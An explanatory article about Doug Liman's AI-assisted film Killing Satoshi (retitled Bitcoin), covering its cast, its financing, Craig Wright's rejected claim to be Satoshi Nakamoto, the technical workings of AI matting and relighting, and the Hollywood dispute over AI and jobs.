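# "Killing Satoshi": a $70 million film with AI-generated sets and lighting, and the dispute over what it means for Hollywood

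## The film, its makers and how it drew attention

*Killing Satoshi* is an American conspiracy thriller about the search for the inventor of Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency. Doug Liman directed it from a script by Nick Schenk, and Casey Affleck, Gal Gadot, Pete Davidson and Isla Fisher star. Liman filmed the actors over 20 days in early 2026 on one soundstage in London, with grey screen on every wall and very little scenery. AI software supplies most of the rest of the picture, including the locations and the light on the actors' faces. The producers put the budget at $70 million. They renamed the film *Bitcoin* in April 2026, and some journalists call it *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi*.

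The producers bill the film as the "first fully-generated, studio-quality AI feature film", according to TheWrap's report from the set, *Inside Doug Liman's $70 Million AI-Made Movie Starring Casey Affleck* (15 April 2026). "Fully-generated" is an overstatement, because a real camera filmed the cast, their costumes and a few props, and the software makes what surrounds them.

### Makers and cast

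The project began with the producer Ryan Kavanaugh, who wanted to make a film about the mystery of Bitcoin's creator. About three years before the shoot he hired Schenk, the writer of *Gran Torino* and *The Mule*, to draft a script, and then took it to Liman, the director of *The Bourne Identity* and *Edge of Tomorrow*. In early 2025 the producer Lawrence Grey and the executive producer Garrett Grant joined to set up a studio and a way of working. Ryan Kavanaugh, Grey, Grant and Matt Kavanaugh founded Acme AI & FX, the company that made the film, with offices in Los Angeles and London. Liman's AI company, 30 Ninjas, also worked on the film.

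The film's producers also own a company that plans to make other films the same way, so they gain if others see *Killing Satoshi* as proof that the method works. Much of what is publicly known about the method and its cost comes from interviews they gave while looking for buyers.

The heads of department came from conventional big-budget films. Henry Braham, the cinematographer, shot *Superman* and the third *Guardians of the Galaxy*. Oliver Scholl, the production designer, worked with Liman on *Edge of Tomorrow*, and Richard Sale, the costume designer, worked on *Eternals*.

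In the script, Affleck plays Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist who says he invented Bitcoin, and Davidson plays Calvin Ayre, a gambling and cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Wright and Ayre are real people. Gadot plays Charlotte "Lotte" Miller, a war correspondent and former fashion model whom Ayre recruits to write an investigative report about Wright. The producers had not announced Fisher's role when she joined the cast, according to *Gal Gadot & Isla Fisher Join Pete Davidson's Retitled Thriller Movie*, on the film site ComingSoon.

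### Craig Wright, the High Court and Calvin Ayre's money

Bitcoin is a digital currency that no bank or government issues. A network of computers records every payment in a shared ledger called the blockchain. Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the design in 2008, released the software soon after, and later fell silent. Nakamoto earned many bitcoins by running the early network, and those coins have not moved since 2010. They were worth nearly $120 billion at August 2025 prices, according to The Block's *Pete Davidson, Casey Affleck to star in 'Killing Satoshi'* (2025). A 2024 HBO documentary tried to identify Nakamoto and named Peter Todd, an early Bitcoin developer, who denied it.

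Wright made headlines around the world in 2016 by claiming to be Nakamoto, and the script is built on that claim. In the synopsis that accompanied the change of title, the producers call the film "the true story of one man's quest to prove" that he created Bitcoin. A second synopsis, which they gave to TheWrap, is less definite. It ends with the question of why, if Wright did not invent Bitcoin, a coalition of the very rich is spending hundreds of millions of dollars to destroy him. The coalition is the Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), a group of technology and cryptocurrency companies.

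COPA took Wright to the High Court in London, which ruled in March 2024 that he is not Satoshi Nakamoto. In a later written judgment, the judge, James Mellor, found that Wright had repeatedly lied to the court and had forged documents to support his story. TheWrap's summary, that Wright's claim "has been debunked by some, including a U.K. court", understates these findings.

The question in the synopsis also has an ordinary answer. *Man Claiming to Have Created Bitcoin Now Working With a Gambling Tycoon* (2017), a Reuters report in Fortune, described how Wright was already working with Ayre to file scores of patents on digital currency and the blockchain. Companies whose business depends on Bitcoin had a good commercial reason to get his claim settled in court, whether or not it was true, so their spending is weak evidence that he is Nakamoto.

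Whether the finished film endorses Wright is unknown. Some cryptocurrency enthusiasts expect it to and are angry. One of them, the podcaster Terence Michael, warned that the plot would suggest Wright is Satoshi, according to *Film "Bitcoin" jeszcze nie powstał, a już oburza. Fani kryptowalut są wściekli*, a September 2026 article on the Polish news site naTemat.pl. At least one journalist has already treated the premise as fact, describing Affleck's part simply as "the real Nakamoto".

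Ayre appears to be both a character in the film and one of its financiers. His financing role rests on a single report from September 2025, when Matthew Belloni wrote in his newsletter for the media company Puck that Ayre was providing a significant portion of the money. Kavanaugh and Grey discussed the film's economics at length with TheWrap, but the resulting article mentions Ayre only as a character and names no investors.

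The report fits what Ayre has done before. He was the main financier of nChain, a company that tried to market blockchain patents and other intellectual property, according to Protos' *Calvin Ayre leaves X after court finds Craig Wright is not Satoshi*. He also reportedly paid for several lawsuits on behalf of Bitcoin Satoshi Vision, or BSV, a rival currency whose backers regard it as the true Bitcoin. One of those suits accused cryptocurrency exchanges of hurting investors by not describing BSV as Bitcoin. The day after the High Court ruled, Ayre announced a break from X and said he still knew that Wright was Satoshi. Ayre has money and reputation at stake in Wright's claim, and if Belloni is right, he is helping to pay for a film in which his own character commissions the investigation of it.

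### How an effects-heavy film is normally made

*Killing Satoshi* became a test case for Hollywood because of how Liman filmed it. His method is easiest to understand by comparison with the usual stages of making a film with many visual effects.

First, a production designer draws and models each place in the script, and the producers decide which places the crew will travel to, which ones carpenters will build as sets, and which ones artists will make on computers.

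Principal photography is the period when the crew films the actors. On a location or a built set, the lighting crew arranges lamps for each new camera position while the cast waits. The camera records the actor and the light together, so sunlight that comes from the left during the shoot also comes from the left in the film.

When the place does not exist or is too expensive to visit, the crew has two common ways of filming an actor against something else. The older one is the green screen. The actor performs in front of an evenly lit green surface, and software later removes everything of that colour. Film-makers like green because there is little of it in human skin. The removal produces a matte, a map saying how much of each pixel belongs to the actor and how much to the background. If α is the actor's share of a pixel, between 0 and 1, the colour of that pixel in the finished picture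 is

α × (actor's colour) + (1 − α) × (new background's colour).

For a pixel in the middle of the actor's chest, α is 1, and for bare screen it is 0. Pixels with values in between are harder. A strand of hair may cover three tenths of a pixel, and if the software gets that share wrong, the hair flickers or gets a hard edge. Green light also bounces off the screen onto skin and hair, and artists have to remove it. Where there was no screen behind the actor, they trace the outline by hand in each frame, and a five-second shot has 120 frames.

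The newer method is the LED wall, which became well known through the *Star Wars* series *The Mandalorian* in 2019. A very large curved display behind the actors shows the scenery during filming. Sensors track the camera, and the picture changes as the camera moves, so near and distant objects shift relative to each other as they would in life. The wall also lights the actors, so a desert sunset on the display casts a glow on them and reflects in their sunglasses. The drawback is that artists have to finish the scenery before the shoot begins.

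Everything after the shoot is post-production. Editors choose and order the shots. Visual-effects artists work out how the real camera moved, build three-dimensional models of the missing surroundings, place virtual lights among them, and have computers calculate what that camera would have seen. They then use the matte to combine this picture with the actor. The lighting often doesn't match. For example, an actor lit from the left looks pasted on in front of a sunset on the right. Fixing this requires relighting, which means changing the light on a person after filming. Relighting is hard to do well because the software needs information about the shape of the face and how skin reflects light.

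A colourist grades the film near the end, adjusting colour and contrast so that shots filmed hours or weeks apart look like one scene. Grading can darken a cheek or make a whole room look warmer, but it cannot convincingly move a nose's shadow from one side of a face to the other.

Liman and Acme left both the settings and the lighting of *Killing Satoshi* for post-production. Their soundstage, which the producers call the grey box, is a former car showroom in West London, wrapped in grey screen and lit evenly from above. TheWrap's reporter found no sign of the usual lighting department. Acme has not named the software it uses, but the general technology is the generative video model, which is trained on video and produces new moving images from text, pictures or other video. Artists can use such a model to make a moving background without first building every wall and lamp in three dimensions.

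### From announcement to December 2026

Little of this was public at first. Variety announced the film on 28 August 2025 as a thriller with two stars attached. In The Block's summary of that announcement, Liman called the story a "David and Goliath" battle and Kavanaugh compared it to *The Social Network*, the 2010 drama about the founding of Facebook. The producers planned a 2026 release and, according to Asianet Newsable's *Pete Davidson, Casey Affleck unite for Bitcoin thriller 'Killing Satoshi'* (2025), meant to start filming in London in October. By late October the start had slipped to November, according to *Nick Schenk Begins Production on Sixth Feature Film, "Killing Satoshi"* (2025), published by Schenk's old college, the Minneapolis College of Art and Design. Filming began at the end of February 2026.

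The film's use of AI had become news two weeks earlier, on 13 February, when Variety reported on a British casting notice. In it, the producers reserved the right to alter actors' performances with generative AI and said that software would create the locations. Until then, as Engadget's *Bitcoin biopic starring Casey Affleck to use AI to generate locations* put it, the film's link to overhyped technology had seemed to "begin and end with cryptocurrency". The timing made the reaction sharper. AI had been a major sticking point in the 2023 contract talks of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, and its British counterpart, Equity, was negotiating its own protections when the notice appeared. The A.V. Club's *Sounds like Doug Liman and Pete Davidson's Bitcoin biopic is being filmed*, which dismisses the computer-made scenery as "AI slop", is typical of the reaction.

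On April 14 the producers announced the new title and the casting of Gadot and Fisher. The next day TheWrap published a report from the set that included the producers' figures for cost and staff.

TheWrap reported in mid-April that filming had ended in March, while other accounts say late April. March is much more likely. At five days a week, a 20-day shoot that began at the end of February would have finished around the end of March, and Liman was already in post-production when TheWrap's article appeared.

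Bordoloi (2026), a scriptwriter and journalist in Mumbai, gave the dispute its bluntest wording in *Killing Satoshi*, an article published on 29 April on the website of the Indian technology company Sify. The headline is that the film's AI pipeline "is Killing Hollywood", but Bordoloi is less certain in the text. He writes that some people call the method the future of film-making and others call it the end of Hollywood, and that "Both could be right."

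In May the producers took the film to the market at Cannes, where distributors from many countries buy the rights to show films. It still had no American distributor on 22 May, according to *Doug Liman's 'Bitcoin' Will Have AI-Enhanced Versions of Zuckerberg, Putin* (Ruimy, 2026) on the film site World of Reel.

Gadot drew the next wave of coverage. On 31 August, Loving (2026) reported in *Gal Gadot Defends Starring in AI Movie With Casey Affleck* that she had told the podcast *Happy Sad Confused* she did not want to be left behind. Her lawyers had spent six months on the contract. She enjoyed the shoot, but five months later she had not "seen a single shot", she said in an excerpt in The A.V. Club's *Gal Gadot would be "out of the game completely"*.

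The film was still in post-production on 9 September, according to naTemat.pl, and journalists were calling it upcoming in October. In April the producers had allowed 30 weeks for post-production, a period that would have ended in late October if counted from the end of March, or in November if counted from late April. They first planned to release the film in 2026, which has less than four weeks left as of 5 December.

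## How the film was made, step by step

The producers have described the order of the work in some detail, but not the software. Kavanaugh told TheWrap only that it is "a new method" of combining the performances with the backgrounds. IBTimes UK's *How Ryan Kavanaugh's New Venture*, a profile of Acme that reads much like an advertisement, says the company has more than 40 patents granted or pending and refused to demonstrate its planning software to the press. No clips or images of the result were available in the spring, according to No Film School's *Doug Liman Just Shot a $70M AI Thriller in a Gray Box*.

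But researchers have published programs that do the same jobs and tested them on short clips and still pictures. Their papers from 2025 and 2026 show how a process like Acme's can work and where it tends to go wrong, but not which techniques Acme chose.

An invented scene makes the process easier to follow. Lotte, played by Gadot, questions Craig Wright, played by Affleck, on a hotel terrace in Antigua at sunset. He climbs stone steps to reach her, sits down at a table and drinks from a glass. Antigua is one of about 200 locations in the script, but the rest of the scene is made up.

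### Designing the terrace

Scholl started on the sets in October 2025, nearly five months before the shoot. His team worked in a largely traditional way, with hand drawings, 3D models and renderings (realistic pictures that a computer makes from a model). They then fed these pictures to the AI program, which generated versions of the sets before filming began. To cover 200 locations in that time, they had to complete about ten a week.

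Scholl told TheWrap that this differs from typing a request into ChatGPT and accepting whatever comes back, because his team's prompt already contains a picture they made. The picture does limit what the program can produce. The words "hotel terrace in Antigua at sunset" fit many terraces, so a program given only those words may produce a new one each time. A drawing fixes where the steps and the sea are. A 3D model fixes more, since artists can render it from any camera position and use each view to guide a different shot. Scholl's team had such models, but nobody has reported whether they used them this way.

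Braham lit each scene in the AI program. Bordoloi adds that Braham worked from the virtual sets made before the shoot. Since the final lighting is added in post-production, his early work was probably a plan that the artists would later apply to the actors. For the terrace, for example, he might put the sun low on the left, so Affleck would know which side to shade his eyes on even though the lamps above him stayed the same all day.

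An LED wall would have fixed the sunset in the footage during filming. Liman didn't use one, so he can still move the sun after the shoot, but he filmed the actors without the scene's real light on their faces.

Some tools narrow that gap by giving the director a preview. One developer, Malai, told the trade magazine VFX Voice that film-makers can build an environment with his company's AI models, see a real actor in it, and get nearly finished images in "minutes to hours". Liman may have had something similar on his stage, but none of the accounts of the shoot mention it.

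### Filming in the grey box

The A.V. Club reported that the February casting notice called the stage a "markerless performative capture stage". "Markerless" usually means that the actors don't wear the dots that motion-capture cameras follow. The walls, however, were marked with large Xs, which No Film School plausibly took to be tracking marks. Software can calculate how the camera moved by following fixed points from frame to frame, because near points shift across the picture more than distant ones. The generated terrace has to match the camera's movement, or the actors will seem to slide over it.

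According to Bordoloi, tape on the floor showed where walls, windows and staircases would be. The construction team built plain stairs and platforms so Affleck could really climb to the terrace. The cast wore the costumes that will appear in the film, and Affleck had prosthetic make-up. Filming these things saves the artists a lot of difficult work, because when a man sits down, his jacket creases and his weight shifts in ways that are hard to fake.

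If the crew filmed all 200 locations in the 20-day schedule, they averaged ten a day. To change location in the grey box, they moved the stairs, laid new tape and kept filming under the same lamps.

TheWrap reported that tests with blue and green screens gave "subpar" results, but didn't give a reason. The most likely reason, though this is an inference, is that these screens reflect coloured light onto actors. An ordinary green screen stands behind the actor, but the screen here covers the whole room, so a white collar would pick up green from every side. Grey walls also reflect light onto the actors, but without a strong colour.

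An experiment with a different program gives this explanation some support. *FreeCHROMA* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that puts a filmed person into a generated setting. The researchers normally train it on people whose lighting they have altered, to teach it to correct mismatches. When they left out that training, the program tended to carry stage lighting and colour casts into the new scene, and its score for matching light fell from 7.96 to 6.96 out of 10. The fully trained program coped much better, so this kind of software can work with a colour cast, although the cast makes the task harder.

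A grey suit, grey hair or a shadow can look much like a grey wall, so software can't separate them by colour alone. It has to recognise the outline of a person, which became practical only when researchers trained neural networks to do it.

The room's design fits the advice in *Capture Stage Environments* (Dröge, Plack and colleagues, 2025), which draws on work at a University of Bonn stage with 40 cameras and 46 lights. The paper recommends a mostly uniform background and dull surfaces instead of glossy ones. It also warns that fine hair disappears in front of a bright lamp and suggests spreading the light over a larger area. Acme's even overhead lighting is consistent with that suggestion, although a low camera pointed up at Affleck could still catch a lamp behind his hair.

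### Cutting out the actors

Once Liman has chosen a take, the first technical job is usually to make the matte. The formula that combines an actor with a new background also describes the pixel that the camera recorded. In symbols,

C = αF + (1 − α)B

where C is the pixel's colour, F the actor's and B the background's, and α is again the actor's share.

Take a pixel on the edge of Wright's pale jacket, blurred a little because he is moving. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, the jacket has a brightness of 0.8 and the grey wall 0.5. The jacket covers six tenths of the pixel. The camera records

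0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68.

The new background is a dark sea with a brightness of 0.1, so the correct result is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52.

If the software sets α at 0.7, it subtracts 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, from the recorded 0.68 to remove the wall's contribution, when it should subtract 0.20. That leaves 0.53. Adding 0.3 × 0.1 for the sea gives 0.56, which is about 8% too bright. One such pixel would not matter, but a row of them makes a pale line around the jacket, and the line flickers if the error changes from frame to frame.

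The size of the error is the mistake in α multiplied by the difference between the old and new backgrounds, here 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Grey also helps here, because a wall at 0.5 is never more than 0.5 away from any new background, while a white wall could be almost 1 away if the new background is a dark cave. Mistakes against a green screen also leave a green fringe, which is easier to notice than a grey one.

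Hair and motion blur contain many of these mixed pixels. *VideoMaMa* (2026) takes a rough outline that marks each pixel as either person or background and turns it into a matte with partial values. According to *MatAnyone 2* (2025), the most common mistakes include leaving a hard edge, as if the actor had been cut out with scissors, and confusing parts of the person with the background. An older program in that paper's comparison blurred the hair instead.

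The newest programs do better. *TokenMatte* (2026) got the best results on three standard video tests without a hand-made outline as a guide. In a difficult sequence with curly hair, one older program produced a fuzzy edge and another merged neighbouring strands, while *TokenMatte* kept them apart. On still photographs of people and animals, the largest program in *High-Fidelity Image Matting with Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) made errors 30% to 44% smaller than an earlier method, though the two performed about equally well on a set of artificial images. The program works directly on pixels, whereas many image generators work on a compressed version of the picture, where single hairs easily get lost. Tests on still pictures can't show whether the results would flicker in video.

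Scores like these may overstate how well the software works on a stage, because such programs learn from videos that differ from stage footage. Dröge and colleagues found that ordinary matting programs performed poorly on footage from their stage. They gave a program a picture of the empty stage and retrained it on 41 images where it had failed, which they had roughly corrected by hand. Error fell by 75% on one standard measure and 36% on another, but they tested this on only 14 hand-checked images. Even after retraining, a faster version of the program still made mistakes at edges and left holes in people.

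Acme is well placed to do the same because it has 20 days of footage from one evenly lit room. Correcting Affleck's hair in one shot could improve the next hundred shots. InterPositive, which Affleck's brother Ben founded, already adapts its model to each film by training it further on that production's footage, according to TheWrap.

### Putting a sunset on a face

With the matte done, Wright is standing in front of a sunset but still has the light of a car showroom on his face. A simple model of relighting starts from the fact that

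recorded brightness = share of light the surface reflects × light falling on it.

Suppose his skin reflects half the light, and the overhead lamps give each cheek a light level of 1. The camera records 0.5 on both. Braham's sunset has a level of 1.4 on the left cheek and 0.2 on the right. The software divides each recorded value by the old level, 1, to remove the old light, then multiplies by the new level. The left cheek becomes 0.7 and the right 0.1. By doing this separately for red, green and blue, the software can also turn the left cheek orange.

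Flat light makes the division easy because the old light level is nearly the same everywhere. If a hard lamp on the left had given the right cheek a level of 0.02, the camera would have recorded 0.01. To recover the skin's reflectance, the software would have to divide by 0.02, which would multiply the camera's noise by 50. The software would also have to find the exact edge of the shadow beside Wright's nose, because a small error there would leave a bright or dark line.

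The flat light makes the shape of a face harder for the software to work out, because shading is one of the main clues. With little shading in the footage, the software relies more on what it learned from other faces when it places the new shadow of the nose. Light from above isn't perfectly even either, because brows shade the eyes a little. The simple formula also fails for mirror-like surfaces. Wright's eyes may reflect the ceiling lamps, and dividing by the light level won't remove those reflections. An artist has to paint them out and add a reflection of the sun.

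*A Bridge from Paste to Place* (2026) surveys earlier work and shows that methods for separating a surface's own colour from the light on it are well established. Some newer methods use generative models guided by the lighting of the new setting. One of these, IC-Light, was trained partly on the physical rule that a picture of an object under two lamps should equal the sum of the pictures taken under each lamp alone.

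Film crews already use simpler forms of this. Beeble's program SwitchLight takes ordinary video and produces separate images that show the surfaces in it and how they respond to light. A visual-effects artist named Olmos used it to speed up relighting on the television series *Superman & Lois*, according to CGW's *Compositing in the Age of AI-Enabled VFX*. With the workflow in USC Viterbi's *Bringing Digital Light to Live-Action Filmmaking* (2025), a film-maker can choose between a harsh side light and a dim blue one after filming an actress. Liman's method is unusual mainly because it leaves the lighting of an entire film until after the shoot.

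Video is harder to relight than photographs. In *HarmoVid*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) note that the light often jitters when software relights each frame separately. They removed the flicker from clips relit this way and used the corrected clips to train a program that processes all the frames together, which made the light much steadier.

The terrace at sunset would also test a weakness that *ANYPORTAL* (2025) reports. When IC-Light worked from a picture of the new background, the light on the person was too weak and there was no backlight, which in this scene would be the bright rim of sun around Wright's hair. When it worked from a written description, the effect was strong but changed over time, and the background no longer moved with the camera. *ANYPORTAL* combined the two approaches in two steps, which improved the lighting.

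### Generating the terrace around them

The closest published parallel to the whole process is *FreeCHROMA*. It takes a filmed performance, its matte, one to three pictures of the desired place and, optionally, a written instruction. In symbols,

V = G(F, M, R, c)

where V is the finished clip, G the program, F the filmed person, M the matte, R the reference pictures and c the text. The pictures do not have to match the camera's position. For the terrace, R could be three of Scholl's renderings.

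The program starts with random noise and removes a little at a time until a clip remains, using the performance and the reference pictures throughout. It generates the steps, the sea and the sky and adjusts the light on Wright at the same time, so there is no separate relighting stage.

Wu and colleagues had no large collection of scenes filmed both on a stage and on location, so they made training data from ordinary videos. Software cut the people out of each video and changed the light on them. It also erased the people from one to three frames and changed the viewpoint of what remained. The researchers then trained their program to rebuild the original video from these altered pieces. The program learned to match light to camera movement because the two already match in real videos.

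They tested it on 500 filmed performances, each paired with two sets of background pictures, for 1,000 cases in total. Another AI model scored the results out of 10. A separate test compared the camera movement in each generated clip with that in the original.

| Program | Person preserved | Edges | Person fits the scene | Light matches | Camera error, as share of its path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
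| *FreeCHROMA* | 9.90 | 8.17 | 7.73 | 7.96 | 4.0% |
| VACE | 9.85 | 7.84 | 7.58 | 7.86 | 4.5% |
| Bernini | 9.18 | 6.59 | 6.48 | 7.13 | 5.5% |
| Lumen | 9.78 | 6.72 | 6.47 | 7.04 | 9.1% |

VACE and Bernini are general video programs, and *FreeCHROMA*'s lead over VACE is small. Bernini scored better than *FreeCHROMA* on some general measures, including the steadiness of the background. The comparison is a little unfair to the program in *Lumen* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), because it received a written description of the place while the others received pictures. Its weak results still suggest how much control a film-maker loses by relying on words.

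The marks need some caution because the AI judge received only 12 frames of each clip and could easily miss brief flicker. It also received no reference pictures, so the marks don't measure whether the program built the place the designer had drawn. A production designer would care about that more than anything else in the table. The 4% camera error also matters, because over a ten-metre move it amounts to 40 centimetres, which could be enough to make Wright's shoes slide on the steps. The Xs on Acme's walls may help, because artists can use them to measure the camera's path directly.

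*FreeCHROMA* generates every pixel of the finished clip, including the person's face, whereas traditional compositing keeps the filmed pixels and changes their brightness and colour. The generated clip is meant to look the same apart from the light, but it is a new picture of the actor. TheWrap reported that audiences will see "the actual footage of the actors' performances", which is literally true only if Acme keeps the filmed pixels or puts them back afterwards. Kavanaugh's explanation, that the AI builds everything "within the performance frame", could describe either technique. The choice matters to Gadot, who told an interviewer that she "absolutely did not want the AI to have anything to do with" her performance, as Loving reported.

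### Shadows, steps and glass

The matting formula treats the actor and the background as if neither affected the other. In a real place they do, constantly. Dröge and colleagues use a fuller version,

C = αF + (1 − α)(B + δ) + ε

where δ is the change that the person causes in the background, such as a shadow or a reflection, and ε is mainly camera noise.

Wright's shadow on the grey floor is part of δ. If the software treats it as part of Wright, a grey smear follows him onto the terrace. If the software removes it with the floor, he seems to float until he gets a new shadow, which has to point away from the sunset. Better stage design doesn't solve this. Dröge and colleagues concluded that soft shadows, which gather mostly around a person's feet, need a solution in software.

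The terrace should also change the light on Wright. When he walks under a parasol, its shadow should cross his jacket, and warm-colored stone should reflect a little orange light under his chin. On a real terrace, this happens automatically. Software has to calculate where the parasol is relative to his shoulders, and a flat background picture may not contain enough information for that.

The generated stone steps have to cover exactly the plain stairs Affleck climbed in London. If a step is two centimetres too high, his shoe appears to sink into it. A railing between him and the camera needs its own layer, because the basic formula only puts things behind the actor.

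Affleck's glass is also difficult, because a matte can describe it as partly transparent but can't describe how it bends light. The side of a full tumbler shifts and distorts the view through it, which in the footage is a grey wall. Replacing the grey with whatever lies directly behind the glass looks wrong, because the light in that pixel should come from another part of the terrace. An artist can replace the glass with a computer-made one, but the new one has to fit Affleck's fingers. Spectacles cause similar trouble in close-ups, where viewers are looking straight at them.

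### From one shot to the next

An interview scene usually cuts back and forth between two people. The first shot shows Lotte with the hotel behind her, the second shows Wright with the sea behind him, and the third shows Lotte again. If the hotel has four windows in the first shot and five in the third, some viewers will notice, and others will feel that something is wrong.

Wu and colleagues name this as a limitation of their program. It works on short clips and has no lasting memory of a place, so shots generated separately do not match exactly. The problem is inherent to the task, because many different clips can fit the same performance and the same three pictures. Some other methods begin with one edited frame, and even within a single shot, parts of the place outside that frame may drift from the design when the camera turns.

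Scholl's 3D models could avoid this problem. If the artists render the same model from the camera position of every shot, the hotel keeps its four windows, and the generative software only has to add materials and detail. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work, in which every shot draws on a stored representation of the place. Acme's claim to a new method would be much more impressive if the company has solved this problem for 200 locations. A long conversation in one room would be strong evidence that it has, but a trailer of two-second shots wouldn't be enough to tell.

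### Good enough for a cinema screen

IBTimes UK reports that people who have seen Acme's images, whom it does not name, consider them realistic by the standards of a 60-foot screen. That standard is demanding because a 4K cinema picture has nearly nine million pixels (4,096 by 2,160). One version of the matting program in *High-Fidelity Image Matting with Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* works at 1,024 by 1,024, or about one million. If an image 1,024 pixels wide filled a 60-foot screen, each pixel would be 18 millimetres across, compared with 4.5 in 4K.

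Artists can enlarge a small picture with another AI program, but the program has to fill in missing detail, which may differ from frame to frame. They can also process a large picture in overlapping pieces and join them, but the seams may show. If they keep the filmed pixels of the actors, the faces may look sharper than their surroundings, and someone has to match the two.

Colour depth is a less obvious limit. The cameras in Bonn record 12 bits for each colour, or 4,096 levels of brightness, while ordinary online video has 8 bits, or 256 levels. Suppose the brightness of the evening sky over Antigua changes by a tenth of the full range from one side of the picture to the other. A 12-bit image covers that change in about 410 steps, but an 8-bit image has only about 26, and in a 4K picture each would be a band nearly 160 pixels wide. Adding grain can hide the bands, but they come back when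 a colourist increases the contrast. Acme has not published the resolution or colour depth of its images.

### Thirty weeks of corrections

If the finished film lasts two hours, the AI artists have to complete four minutes of it, or 5,760 frames, in each of the 30 weeks of post-production.

A smaller project suggests that much of the time goes into generating shots that are never used. According to *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (Dean, 2026), Kévin Mendiboure made the AI short *Catacombs* alone in 242 hours and generated 3,229 shots for it. That averages one shot every four and a half minutes. A short film rarely has more than a few hundred shots, so he probably discarded most of them. Liman's artists work from footage of real actors, which removes much of the guesswork. It also gives them less freedom, because they have to keep the movement of Affleck's hand as filmed,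 even if the program produces a nicer one.

Small corrections can be difficult in generated pictures. A crew can simply move a chair on a built set, but using a generative program to move one may also change the railing behind it, so the artist has to protect everything that was already right. But Liman can change the scene to noon in the thirtieth week, which no director could do after filming on a real terrace at dusk. His artists would then have to relight both faces, replace every shadow and check the hotel windows again.

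## What the producers, the actors and the critics say

Hardly anyone arguing about *Killing Satoshi* has seen any of it, so the dispute is mostly about its use of AI-generated sets and lighting, and how that will affect other films.

A week after the set report, TheWrap's *Doug Liman's AI Film Hit a Nerve in Hollywood* sorted opinion on AI in film into two camps. One wants AI to help with slow or menial jobs, such as colour correction and simple background swaps, while the other wants it to generate the actors, scenes and dialogue as well. Liman is somewhere between the two, so the producers can point to the real actors and their opponents can point to the missing sets. The set report also came at a bad time for Liman, because Disney laid off 1,000 people that week and Hollywood expected more cuts from the planned merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery.

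### The producers: a film nobody could otherwise afford

When the hostile reactions came in, Kavanaugh told TheWrap that "Hollywood right now is broken" and that making original movies has become "impossible". The script for *Killing Satoshi* had 200 locations, and making it conventionally would have cost an estimated $300 million or more. In his view, it is a mistake to compare the film with a version that employed carpenters and lighting crews in a dozen countries, because no studio would have paid for that version.

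IBTimes UK gives the longest account of why original films have become so hard to finance. A studio has some idea how many people will see a $200 million sequel, but not a $60 million film with an unfamiliar story. Foreign distributors used to cover part of the cost by buying the rights before the shoot, but they now prefer titles they recognise, so more of the risk falls on whoever pays for production. Acme can't change that preference, but it can try to make the film cheaper by doing without location scouts, permits, travel and most set construction. The writer, director, actors and heads of department still work as before.

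The same profile says that filming in Los Angeles had already dropped 40% from its 2022 level and that entertainment companies laid off more than 17,000 people in 2025. It gives no source for either figure. If the figures are roughly right, a lot of film work was disappearing for reasons other than AI, and refusing to use AI would not bring it back.

Kavanaugh responds to the charge that he is cutting jobs by saying that he is cutting time. He says the software needs a specialist in each field to direct it, so a person who understands lighting still chooses the angle and strength of the sun. Grant, who had worked in production for 25 years before he joined Acme, told IBTimes UK that his whole department was intact, but that he no longer needed three weeks of preparation for permits, travel and bad weather. Kevin Reilly, a former executive at HBO, Fox and NBC who now runs the AI company Kartel,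 told TheWrap that work has historically shifted when technology changes, with new jobs created to manage the new tools. He admitted that this is hard to accept for the people who lose the old jobs.

Scholl's evidence deserves some weight because production design is one of the crafts that AI is supposed to be replacing. He called the work "the same process" as on a conventionally shot film, and said it starts with "human intent and human direction". But he is a head of department, and the producers promised from the beginning to keep department heads. Kavanaugh's statement in February, which The A.V. Club quoted, covered "all department heads' jobs, all actor jobs", but did not mention the electricians and carpenters who work under the department heads.

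According to the newsletter FutureParty, the producers also say that everything the software generates is ethically sourced, because it comes from Acme's own data and from the concept art, footage and animatics (rough moving storyboards) that the department heads supplied. This is meant to answer a common complaint, that companies train image and video generators on artists' work without asking. But before a designer can feed drawings into such a program, somebody has to train it, usually on an enormous quantity of other pictures and video. Since Acme has not named its software, outsiders can't tell whose work that was.

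Grey's argument is more political. He calls AI a tool to "democratize filmmaking", meaning that people without a studio's money could make studio-scale films. He told TheWrap that people in Hollywood were apprehensive in public, but that "underneath everyone was understanding" that AI was inevitable and could help. He found colleagues open and even warm if they believed Acme was going about it "in the right way".

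On 22 May, Liman appeared with the founders of 30 Ninjas at Google I/O, Google's conference for software developers. He said that when the project began, he estimated post-production would take 40 years. By May, according to PPC Land, he expected to deliver the film in six months, which would have meant late November. He also called it the first fully AI studio feature, a description with the same flaw as the producers' "fully-generated".

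### Affleck: more like a play

Affleck told TheWrap that he joined mainly because of Liman, who had promised the humour of *The Big Short* with the energy of *The Wolf of Wall Street*. He also liked the idea of using one disruptive technology to tell the story of another. He said "the entire focus" on set was on the performances, and that the work felt more like a Broadway play than the giant event film Liman intends to make.

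Gadot said the actors didn't lose the mood of a scene between shots because they didn't have to wait for new lighting. Sharf quotes her in *Gal Gadot Defends Starring in Movie With AI Sets and Lighting* as saying the cast filmed "on and on and on for 10 hours". She too compared it to theatre.

Critics have disputed this part of the case for the method least. The actors had no sea or hotel to look at, but stage actors regularly work without them. The benefit comes from the even lighting and the bare room, so the actors had it during the shoot, before the artists had finished any of the backgrounds.

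### Bordoloi: the strikes could not stop it

Bordoloi agrees with the producers more than his headline suggests. He accepts that the method makes films cheaper, and he expects it to spread. Unlike them, he dwells on who will lose out and discusses the film in the context of the 2023 strikes.

American screenwriters went on strike in May of that year and actors in July, both seeking limits on AI. The actors won rules requiring producers to get an actor's consent and pay for any digital replica, a computer-made copy of a recognisable person's face, body or voice. Bordoloi believes there was also a "tacit understanding" that Hollywood would not push ahead with AI at full speed. But he writes that during the strikes, other people were already working out how to build AI into production. *Here*, a 2024 film with Tom Hanks, used it ingeniously, and the industry then waited for a big-budget production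 to go much further. He describes *Killing Satoshi* as that production, the first "through the wall of mass resistance".

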